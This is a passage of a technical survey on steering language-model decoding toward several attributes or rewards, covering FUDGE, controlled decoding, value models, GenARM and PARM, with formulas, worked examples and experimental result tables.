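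FUDGE has to run its classifier on each candidate separately, so it scores only the 200 tokens that the base model considers most probable. It cannot choose a token outside this group, even one that suits the attribute better. This restriction did little harm in the topic experiment described below. Doubling the number of candidates to 400 raised the main score from 0.59 to 0.61, and halving it to 100 lowered the score to 0.54. Director, a related method that Shin and colleagues also tested, doesn't need the restriction because it gives the language model a second output layer, which scores the entire vocabulary at once.

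### Three predictors for a line of verse

Yang and Klein's clearest test of several attributes at once was completing rhyming couplets. They took the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had each method write the second. It had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked each line and counted it as a success only if it met all three conditions.

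FUDGE used separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. The metre predictor received only the text so far. The sentence-end predictor also received the number of syllables left, and the rhyme predictor received the text, that number and the required rhyme sound. At each step, FUDGE added the three predictors' log-probabilities to GPT-2's logits with equal weight.

| Method | Success | Grammar score | Perplexity |
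|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as the fine-tuned model, which had learned all three conditions together. If the three conditions were independent and equally difficult, FUDGE's joint success rate of 44% would mean it met each one about 76% of the time. In practice, most of its failures involved the rhyme or ending the sentence on the tenth syllable.

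One of FUDGE's successes shows why predicting the finished line helps. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." "Clear" would already have made sense right after "That's", the seventh syllable, but the line would have been two syllables short. Adding "pretty" moved the rhyme to the tenth syllable, where it belonged.

PPLM's score of zero is weak evidence against gradient steering itself. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor, and suspected that GPT-2's last hidden layer does not contain metre and rhyme information in an easily extracted form. FUDGE's predictors instead took the text itself as input.

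The perplexity figures also need caution, because the measure penalises unusual or old-fashioned verse. FUDGE's perplexity was 60% higher than unsteered GPT-2's, but Shakespeare's was more than seven times GPT-2's. When Yang and Klein measured perplexity with a model fine-tuned on Shakespearean language, FUDGE's was only 32% higher than GPT-2's. Shakespeare's modest success rate is partly due to the checker, which rejects loose rhymes such as "one" and "alone". A fifth of his lines also contain words missing from its pronouncing dictionary.

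### Treating a topic as many small attributes

For topic control, Yang and Klein reused PPLM's word lists and opening phrases. FUDGE treats every word on a topic's list as a separate attribute and predicts whether that word will appear later in the text. Adding all the log-probabilities without scaling them would amount to requiring every word on the list. Yang and Klein instead multiplied each one by $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the length of the list and $\lambda$ is roughly the number of listed words that should appear. They set $\lambda$ to 4, so for a 100-word list, each log-probability would be multiplied by 0.04.

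Counting the listed words would reward a method for repeating them. The main score was therefore the number of different words in each passage that came from a second list. These words were similar in meaning to those on the first list, but the methods had not seen them.

| Method | Unseen topic words per passage | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 37.1 |
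| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 24.9 |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 0.59 | 33.8 |
| PPLM without ranking | 0.48 | 0.78 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 |

FUDGE's lead over PPLM on the main score was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but in direct comparisons human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, against 45% of PPLM's. They also rated FUDGE's passages slightly more fluent (4.16 against 4.05 out of 5). In one of FUDGE's passages about space, "a mysterious ship" lands on Earth. The list included "Earth" but not "ship".

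Weighted decoding had a lower perplexity than unsteered GPT-2, even though it often mostly just repeated the listed words. Raters gave it only 2.50 for fluency. When Yang and Klein measured perplexity with a different language model, Transformer-XL, weighted decoding's rose from 33.8 to 7,802, while FUDGE's stayed at about 43.

Stronger steering produced more topic words but less fluent text. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 8 increased the main score from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5.

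### From two attributes to six

Shin and colleagues measured how much control of one attribute suffers when a user adds another, which the couplet and topic experiments do not show. They used a small dialogue model with 176 million parameters. FUDGE produced the requested emotion in 77.0% of replies when it controlled only emotion, but in 66.2% when it also controlled the type of reply, such as a question or a promise. Its accuracy on the type of reply rose slightly, from 41.1% to 44.2%, though the two figures may come from different test examples. With Director, accuracy on emotion stayed at about 80%, while accuracy on the type of reply fell from 71.0% to 60.7%.

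Shin and colleagues' method, ECO, adjusts the exponents at every step to give more weight to whichever distribution is more certain. The classifier therefore has little effect when grammar requires a word such as "the". ECO raised FUDGE's accuracy by four points when emotion was the only attribute controlled, but by only 0.2 points for emotion and 1.4 for the type of reply when both were controlled.

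For larger numbers of attributes, the best evidence comes from chatbots for language learners. Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, used FUDGE to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model include up to six grammatical constructions in a reply, such as a superlative followed by "in" and a place. A single word can rarely help with several constructions at once, so they replaced the sum with a maximum:

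$$\text{score}(y_t)=(1-\alpha)\,\ell(y_t)+\alpha\max_i\big(g_i(y_t)-\bar g\big)$$

Here $\ell(y_t)$ is the base model's logit, $g_i(y_t)$ is the predicted probability that the finished reply will contain construction $i$, $\bar g$ is an average that the method subtracts, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. At each step, the method steers toward whichever construction a candidate token promotes most. Once the reply contains that construction, the method steers toward the remaining ones.

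By their own measure, the replies contained 59.3% of the requested constructions with FUDGE, 51.5% with fine-tuning and 43.2% with prompting alone. The scoring classifiers had the same design as the steering classifiers, which could have favoured FUDGE. But in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) scored the same replies with GPT-5-nano and found an even larger gap between FUDGE and fine-tuning. They also tried their own method on the task. The table shows the percentage of requested constructions that GPT-5-nano found.

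| Method | 1 requested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 70.6 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 44.7 | 56.2 |
| FUDGE | 81.6 | 72.2 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuning and FUDGE | 86.5 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 8 candidates | 82.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 71.6 |
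| Sequential Monte Carlo, 32 candidates | 86.6 | 86.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 78.1 |

FUDGE's advantage over prompting grew from 11 percentage points with one construction to 23 with six. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the appropriateness of the replies slightly lower with FUDGE (4.31) than with prompting alone (4.45). Combining FUDGE with fine-tuning lowered the rating to 3.45 and, based on GPT-5-nano's counts, did not improve the average.

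Sequential Monte Carlo, which McCurdy and colleagues used, runs many partial responses in parallel and copies the promising ones. Unlike FUDGE and GeDi, which usually generate a single text, it can discard a bad early choice.

Part of its higher score may come from better tests for the attributes. McCurdy and colleagues replaced the trained classifiers with short programs that look for cues such as the word "enjoy" in the unfinished reply, then check the grammar once the reply is complete. GPT-5.4 wrote the programs. After poor early results on eight of the 29 constructions, the researchers rewrote the programs for those eight by hand.

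## Adding value functions for several rewards: controlled decoding

FUDGE works with yes-or-no attributes such as formality, but helpfulness is a matter of degree. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) adapted FUDGE's approach to numerical rewards. Their controlled decoding method predicts the average reward that a partial response will earn if the base model finishes it. Because these predictions are averages, predictions for separate rewards can be added with any weights, even when the objectives conflict.

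### The expected final reward

The value function of a reward $r$ is its average over all the ways the base model might finish the response:

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\big|\,x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

If half of the endings earn a reward of 2 and the other half earn 0, the value is 1. The prefix scorer estimates this value.

To choose the next token, $z$, Mudgal and colleagues weigh a gain against a cost. The gain is the advantage, which is the rise in average final reward if a policy $\pi$ picks the next token and the base model writes the rest:

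$$A(\pi)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V(x,y_{\le t},z)\;-\;V(x,y_{\le t})$$

The base model's own advantage is zero. The cost is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, so the objective is $\lambda A(\pi)-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Its solution is

$$\pi^*(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\big(\lambda V(x,y_{\le t},z)\big)$$

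Here $\lambda$ replaces $1/\beta$ in the earlier formulas, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger steering. The proof is the earlier one for whole responses, applied to a single token.

The objective assumes that the base model will write everything after the next token, although the controller will steer those tokens too. The formula also uses the average reward, whereas the ideal token rule uses the average of the exponentiated reward. As a result, the formula undervalues a token that leads to a few excellent endings.

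### Why the values add

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The value of a combined reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,V_i(x,y_{\le t})$$

and the decoding program can put this sum in place of $V$ in the formula for $\pi^*$.

Suppose someone asks whether wine is safe with a certain medicine, and the reply begins with "Usually". Half of the base model's endings include a warning, and those replies score 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The other half omit it, and those replies score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness. The values are the average scores, 1.5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. If each attribute has a weight of 0.5, the combined rewards are 2 with the warning and 0.5 without it, which average 1.25. Adding the weighted values, 0.75 and 0.5, also gives 1.25.

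The table compares "Usually" with two other possible first tokens, at $\lambda=1$.

| First token | Base model | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | Steered, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Steered, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% | 39% |
| Usually | 30% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 41% | 47% |
| Ask | 20% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 27% | 14% |

A user who changes the weights changes only the arithmetic in the last two columns. The value models stay as they are.

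This sum does not need the independence assumption behind multiplying classifier probabilities. In the earlier example, half of the likely endings were polite and long and the other half were rude and brief. If each attribute earns a reward of 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and each is weighted by 0.5, the values add up to 0.5, which is the reward that every one of those endings earns. But the sum would be the same if half of the endings were both polite and brief and the other half were neither, even though a user who needs both attributes in the same reply would much prefer that case.

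Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same steering formula in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They point out that the value models don't need to be trained together, because they are combined only during generation. Adding an objective requires training only one new value model.

### Two ways to train a prefix scorer

The simpler training method, which Mudgal and colleagues call CD-FUDGE, starts by sampling complete responses from the base model and scoring them with the reward model. As in FUDGE, every prefix gets the label of its finished text, here the reward, and the scorer learns to minimise the squared error:

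$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the scorer's weights. Any single label can be far from the true value. For example, if a prefix's endings earn 2 or 0 with equal probability, its true value is 1, but each label is either 2 or 0. Minimizing squared error moves the prediction toward the average of the labels, so with enough samples it approaches 1. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions and with responses sampled from the base model, this training converges to the same solution as training on the true values.

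Their other method, CD-Q, learns from the scorer's own predictions one token further on. The target for an unfinished prefix is

$$v_t=\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z)$$

and the target for a finished response is its actual reward. Suppose the base model continues with one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the scorer currently predicts rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 after them. The target is 0.84 + 0.12 = 0.96. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a Bellman target. During each update, training treats the target as fixed and moves only the prediction. Accurate values therefore spread backward from the ends of responses, where the reward is known, to their beginnings.

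CD-Q averages over next tokens instead of using one sampled ending, which reduces noise, but errors in later predictions carry over into earlier ones. It can also learn from responses that the base model did not generate, as long as the base model's next-token probabilities are available. Han and colleagues use TD($\lambda$), a standard technique that blends the two kinds of target (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to steering strength).

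When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

### Steering by token or by block

Tokenwise decoding applies the formula for $\pi^*$ at every step. Han and colleagues score only the base model's $k$ most probable tokens, as FUDGE does, but they give all other tokens the average value of those $k$ instead of ruling them out. They also tried training a network to estimate the values of all possible next tokens at once, but the large vocabulary made this difficult. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still relies on scoring the top $k$ candidates.

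Blockwise decoding uses the same scorer less often, to choose among $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each. With several objectives, it keeps the continuation with the highest weighted sum of values.

The strength parameter $\lambda$ plays no part in this choice. Multiplying every weight by ten would steer tokenwise decoding ten times as hard but would leave the choice of block unchanged. Blockwise steering gets stronger when $K$ rises or when the blocks get shorter, because the program then chooses among more options or chooses more often. Mudgal and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting KL divergence:

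$$\text{KL}\;\le\;\Big(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\times\text{number of blocks}$$

Choosing among six blocks three times has a limit of 2.9, the same as choosing once among 50 complete responses. In the paper's test of making replies longer, blockwise CD-Q with $K=6$ reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. With blockwise decoding, the program can also show the user each block as soon as it chooses it, whereas best-of-K has to finish every response first.

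The helpfulness and harmlessness test used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, to reply to Reddit conversations. A larger model judged how often the steered reply was better than an unsteered one (the win rate). Tokenwise steering offered little improvement over the other methods tested. Blockwise steering helped substantially with either scorer, but it did not match best-of-K. The longest blocks tested had 32 tokens, and shorter blocks generally gave a worse win rate for the same divergence.

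### Two and three objectives at once

Mudgal and colleagues tested one combination of objectives. When they used blockwise CD-FUDGE to steer replies with a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness, the replies became longer than the base model's. Adding a second scorer that rewarded brevity returned replies to the base model's length but lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The experiment shows that a user can add an objective during generation and get a visible change in the intended direction. It provides little evidence about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because a single reward model covered both and no weight could shift the balance between them. The win rate may have been lower because shorter replies left out something useful, or because the judging model favoured longer replies regardless of content.

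Han and colleagues combined three rewards for summaries: whether the source article supports everything in the summary, whether the summary captures the main ideas, and whether it is concise. They trained a value model for each reward and added their values with equal weights to steer a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. All three rewards rose, with no trade-off between them. The combination also beat a model fine-tuned on the sum of the rewards, whose training swung between objectives and ended up favouring one.

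A good summary can satisfy all three of these criteria, so the test was easier than one with opposed goals. Han and colleagues also used only equal weights. When they varied the steering strength for single rewards, raising it for brevity steadily reduced the average word count, and raising it for formality changed an explanation of data compression from jokes to technical prose. Smooth control of each reward separately is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that a 3-to-1 ratio of weights will produce the balance a user wants.

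### How accurate the scorers are

All of this depends on accurate predictions, and the predictions of human preferences were poor. Mudgal and colleagues checked how often each scorer agreed with people about which of two complete replies was better, using 1,500 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Agreement on training pairs | Agreement on test pairs |
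|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE scorer | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q scorer | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. The scorers were trained on this reward model's ratings, but their margin over guessing was more than a third smaller than the reward model's. The test was also easier than their real task, because they were given the whole reply and didn't have to predict how it would end. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to noisy training data. They consider good accuracy on this test necessary but not sufficient for a reliable scorer.

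Better predictions lead to better text. To measure the scorer's error, Han and colleagues estimated true values by finishing each partial answer ten times and averaging the rewards. When they increased the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the scorer's mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676, and the reward of the steered text rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

Errors do more damage when objectives conflict, because the true differences between tokens largely cancel while the errors usually do not. Suppose one token is better than another by 1 point on helpfulness and worse by 0.8 on harmlessness. With equal weights, its lead is only 0.1. An error of 0.3 in either difference shifts the total by 0.15, which is enough to reverse the order.

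### Using a scorer with another base model

Value functions transferred well between base models in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, although each is defined by how one particular model would finish a response and could become useless when a developer replaces that model. They trained CD-Q with PaLM 2-XXS and applied it, without retraining, to two other models in the same family: PaLM 2-S for response length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases it performed about as well as best-of-K.

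Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, trained a scorer on text from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested whether it also worked with other sizes of Llama. The scorer raised the original model's score on an instruction-following task from 1.6 to 13.3. It produced similar gains for a 1-billion-parameter model, from −7.7 to 3.8, and an 8-billion-parameter model, from 7.7 to 20.4. A scorer only has to rank continuations correctly, so it can still work when the new model's average reward is much higher or lower.

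The content of a scorer's training text may matter more than whether the model being steered generated it. Liu and colleagues trained one safety scorer on replies from a standard Llama model and another on replies from a version with its safety training removed. They then used each scorer to steer both models on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

| Steered model | No scorer | Scorer from standard model | Scorer from uncensored model |
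|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama 3 | 92.9% safe | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored Llama 3 | 65.3% safe | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The scorer from the uncensored model did better in both rows. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had learned from a wider variety of replies. The test had only 200 prompts, so the gap in the first row amounts to about three replies.

Controlled decoding can also steer a model whose weights are private. Han and colleagues obtained the five most probable next tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and reweighted them with a 1-billion-parameter value model to improve its use of a home-search tool. When the prompt included a worked example, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5%. All of these transfer tests used one scorer at a time. If several scorers were combined and some transferred better than others, the balance between objectives could change even if the weight assigned to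 each scorer stayed the same.

### MAVIS and values for a steered model

The assumption that the base model will finish the response becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. Liu and colleagues therefore train the scorer in rounds. They sample four responses to each prompt from the base model and train a scorer on them, then use that scorer to steer the model, sample new responses and train again. The second round trains the scorer on the kind of text it will score during steering. In a dialogue test with blockwise search, the average reward was 2.8 after one round, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. For summaries, the second round added only 0.05 to a reward of 4.25. Each experiment optimised a single reward.

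*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) extends iterative training to several objectives. It trains a small value model for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. During generation, it combines these models' predictions using the user's weights and raises or lowers the base model's token probabilities accordingly. The training algorithm is designed to improve the trade-off between reward and KL divergence with each round.

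Iterative training complicates adding values because the sum is exact only when every value model predicts reward for responses finished by the same policy. If a helpfulness model learns from text steered toward helpfulness, and a harmlessness model from text steered toward harmlessness, each predicts the reward of endings that the combined controller may never produce. Training both on text steered with one set of weights would make the sum exact again, but only for the policy with those weights. If users can change the weights freely, the sum is only approximate.

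Carleton and colleagues nevertheless found that MAVIS had a better Pareto frontier than two kinds of alternative. One fine-tunes a separate model for each objective and combines the models afterward. The other trains a single value model that takes the preference weights as an input. The second comparison is more relevant here because both methods steer with values, but MAVIS adds separate predictions while the single model learns the combinations directly. The benchmark site Wizwand lists MAVIS rewards of 2.54 for helpfulness, 2.77 for harmlessness and 2.47 for humour on Anthropic's dialogue data. It doesn't list the weights, so these figures don't show the trade-offs between rewards.

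### Doubts about summing, and later variants

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Merge and Guide* that running several value models side by side and combining their outputs gave relatively poor control over the trade-off. They instead average the weights of the value models, in proportion to the user's preferences, and steer with the single merged network, which also saves memory and time. The case for merging is empirical, because averaging the weights of two networks does not in general average their predictions, and so merging has no counterpart to the exact rule for adding expected values. That rule, however, covers only exact values, and adding the predictions of learned value models also adds their errors.

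Xie and colleagues also question whether one fixed base model can serve every user. They tested three models, one with ordinary fine-tuning, one tuned for faithful summaries and one tuned for a general summary reward, steering each with a value model at a range of strengths. Each model's results stayed in a small cluster that fell far short of covering the possible trade-offs between the two rewards. Steering can only reweight the continuations that a model offers, so even a good value model helps little if all of them are poor for a given preference. Xie and colleagues therefore merge fine-tuned models to build a new base model for each set of weights, which loses the main convenience of steering, that the language model stays unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which cannot find high-reward responses outside the base model's usual range.

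Several variants keep separate value functions or scores but use them differently when choosing text. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) uses one kind of value function for single tokens and another for longer chunks. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) chooses each block under the least favourable weights on the rewards. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) treats safety as a limit on cost. It calibrates how heavily that cost counts against the reward, then passes the combined score to the user's preferred decoding method.

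Value functions are also used with models that reason at length before answering. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to choose blocks for DeepSeek models. With a weighted vote among the final answers, this made better use of extra computing than best-of-K or a simple majority vote. But voting changes what the score should measure. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that the expected final reward is the ideal score when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion. If the search combines several answers, the value of another continuation also depends on the answers already collected. Blockwise decoding also discards $K-1$ prefixes at every step, and the survey notes that learned value models generally cannot guarantee that a discarded prefix was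 bad.

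## Guiding with small token-level reward models: GenARM, PARM and UniARM

Controlled decoding trains a separate value function from a reward model. ARGS skips this training and scores unfinished text with the reward model itself. At each step, it appends each of the base model's most probable tokens to the text so far, scores the result with an ordinary reward model, and adds the score to the token's log-probability. However, ordinary reward models are unreliable on unfinished text. GenARM, PARM and UniARM instead use reward models that assign a reward to every token.

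### Why fragments get unreliable scores

A reward model usually learns from pairs of complete responses in which someone has marked one as better. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between their rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer $y_w$, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

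This loss covers only complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise it and still give unfinished text arbitrary scores. In their example, the model gives every unfinished text a score of zero and assigns the whole reward at the last token, so using it to guide generation would have no effect until that token.

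To fix this, they also trained on fragments, assuming that the better of two responses also has the better opening. In a follow-up, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed how this can fail. Suppose the best response to a prompt begins with the same words as two poor ones, and a mediocre response loses to the best one but beats the other two. The shared opening then loses two of its three comparisons with the mediocre response's opening, so it scores lower even though it can lead to the best response.

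The follow-up also criticises controlled decoding for scoring tokens by their average reward. If a token leads to rewards of 6 and −6 equally often, its value is 0, so it ranks below a token that always leads to 4. The proposed alternative, FaRMA, scores a partial text by the best ending it could have, which here would be 6. This is right for a controller that can reliably find the best ending, but one that samples its tokens may well end up with the −6. FaRMA also scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, whereas ARGS runs its reward model once per candidate. On a summarisation dataset, FaRMA took an average of 3 seconds to generate text, compared with 19.4 for existing methods.

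### GenARM: a reward made of log-probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, also get all the scores in one pass, by giving the reward model the form of a language model. The reward of a response is its log-probability under that model:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_r$ is a trainable next-token distribution, and each term of the sum is one token's reward. A token with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6. This is an *autoregressive reward model*. It learns from the same preference pairs as an ordinary reward model, with almost the same loss:

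$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\beta_r\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big)$$

The loss compares only the totals, but training can change a total only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. When two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, so the difference between the totals comes from the tokens after the responses diverge. Xu and colleagues trained one such model on harmlessness preferences and applied it to two replies about dealing with people who disagree with you. It gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel".

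The constant $\beta_r$ sets the scale of the log-probability differences between responses. For the model to assign an 88% probability to one response being better, the two responses' log-probabilities must differ by 4 when $\beta_r$ is 0.5, and by 200 when it is 0.01. A reward model trained with a small $\beta_r$ therefore tends to steer generation more strongly at the same weight.

GenARM's loss closely resembles that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a language model on preference pairs. But it doesn't measure log-probabilities relative to one particular base model, as DPO's loss does, so the same reward model can steer several base models.

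For several objectives, Xu and colleagues train one reward model each and combine them at every token:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i\pi_r^{(i)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\,w_i/\beta}$$

The program multiplies each reward model's log-probabilities by $w_i/\beta$, adds the results to the base model's logits and applies the softmax. In a made-up example, someone asks whether the mushrooms in their garden are edible, and $\beta$ is 1.

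| First token | Base model | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Steered, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Steered, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 50% | 5% | 33% | 58% |
| Some | 30% | 40% | 35% | 47% | 35% |
| No | 20% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 7% |

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can, in principle, be written as a log-probability without losing anything. The conversion exponentiates the reward, divides by the sum of the exponentiated rewards over all possible responses, and takes the logarithm. For a given prompt, the resulting log-probability differs from the original reward by the same amount for every response, so it ranks the responses identically and leads to the same ideal steered model.

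However, the proof applies to whole responses, and the token rule only approximates the ideal model because it rescales the probabilities at every step. Suppose the base model and the reward model both give the first tokens A and B 50% each. B has only one ending, while A has two, which get 50% each from the base model but 90% and 10% from the reward model. With $\beta=1$, the ideal model starts with A 33% of the time, but the token rule does so 50% of the time. GenARM therefore depends on training to make the token rewards account for later tokens well enough. Xu and colleagues note that the trained rewards do take later tokens into account under one theory of how people judge responses.

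In a test with one overall preference, GPT-4 compared replies to 300 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. It preferred GenARM's reply over ARGS's in 65% of comparisons and ARGS's in 26%. Against a model fine-tuned with DPO, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%.

The multi-objective test used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, which labels each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model was Alpaca-7B, and GPT-4 judged replies to 500 prompts. GenARM achieved a better frontier than parameter merging, which averages the parameters of models fine-tuned for each objective. It about matched reinforcement learning, which needs a new training run for every set of objective weights. When asked how to post a tweet that looks like the president's, the model steered with equal weights on the two objectives advised against it and suggested a parody account.

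Xu and colleagues had to adjust the weights somewhat by hand. They trained the helpfulness model with $\beta_r=0.5$ and the harmlessness model with $\beta_r=0.01$, then varied the helpfulness coefficient from 0 to 1 as the harmlessness coefficient fell from 5 to 0. Rewards from separately trained models have no common unit, so equal weights don't necessarily balance the two attributes until the rewards are suitably scaled.

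### PARM: one reward model for every set of weights

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), co-written by GenARM's lead author, Yuancheng Xu, raises two objections to GenARM. First, each added objective requires more computation, because every reward model has to run at every token. Second, the reward models are trained independently, so their rewards may conflict when added, in which case the text does not match the requested weights.

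In theory, separately trained rewards can be added, as exact value functions can, but learned models contain errors, their scales differ, and the token rule is approximate.

PARM trains a single autoregressive reward model that takes the preference weights as an input. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a large weight matrix $\theta_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. PARM puts a small square matrix between them. With $\alpha$ for the list of preference weights and $s$ for a fixed scaling factor, the adapted matrix is

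$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_0+s\,B\,W(\alpha)\,A$$

The middle matrix has two blocks, which split the adapter into a shared part and a preference-specific part:

$$B\,W(\alpha)\,A=B_1W_1A_1+B_2W_2(\alpha)A_2$$

$W_1$ stays the same for every user, and a linear layer computes $W_2(\alpha)$ from the weights. In the experiments, both matrices are 4 by 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and two objectives, the adapter has about 65,600 trainable numbers, only 32 of them in the linear layer. Because the layer is linear, $W_2$ at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.3 times the matrix for pure helpfulness plus 0.7 times the matrix for pure harmlessness.

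The middle matrix also makes the adapter more flexible. Ordinary LoRA of rank 8 pairs each column of $B$ with one row of $A$, giving 8 pairings. A full 8 by 8 middle matrix would allow all 64, and PARM's two 4 by 4 blocks allow 32.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of preference weights and compute the adapter for it.
2. Calculate the preference loss on a batch of data for each objective.
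3. Multiply each loss by its weight, add the results and update the adapter.

This ties the reward directly to the weights. Suppose one answer is more helpful, the other is more harmless, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The loss on this pair alone is lowest when the model gives the helpful answer a 75% chance of being preferred. Adding separately trained rewards doesn't provide this calibration, because the outcome depends on how large a gap each model happened to learn between the answers. However, PARM's loss counts only which answer won on each objective, so a slightly risky answer and a very dangerous one can count the same.

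### Hypervolume and PARM's results

Lin and colleagues compared the methods with two measures. *Hypervolume* measures how much of the space of possible rewards a frontier covers. With two rewards, each result forms one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a shared reference point that is worse than every result. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With a reference point of (0, 0), the results (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5, and adding (2, 2) raises it to 6. With three rewards, the rectangles become boxes.

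The *mean inner product* is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its preference weight, averaged over all the settings tested. Lin and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the text matches the requested weights, but it partly measures how high the rewards are. At equal weights, rewards of (4, 0) and (2, 2) both score 2, although only the second pair is balanced.

The safety test again used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, with 8,000 examples for training and 1,500 for testing. Two public reward models scored the replies at eleven weight settings. The assistant test used Anthropic's dialogue data, three rewards (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) and 36 weight settings. In this test, reward models built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama guided the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

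| Steered model | Hypervolume, GenARM | Hypervolume, PARM | Mean inner product, GenARM | Mean inner product, PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, safety | 99.3 | 113.4 | 0.80 | 2.59 |
| Alpaca-65B, safety | 114.8 | 121.7 | 1.81 | 3.46 |
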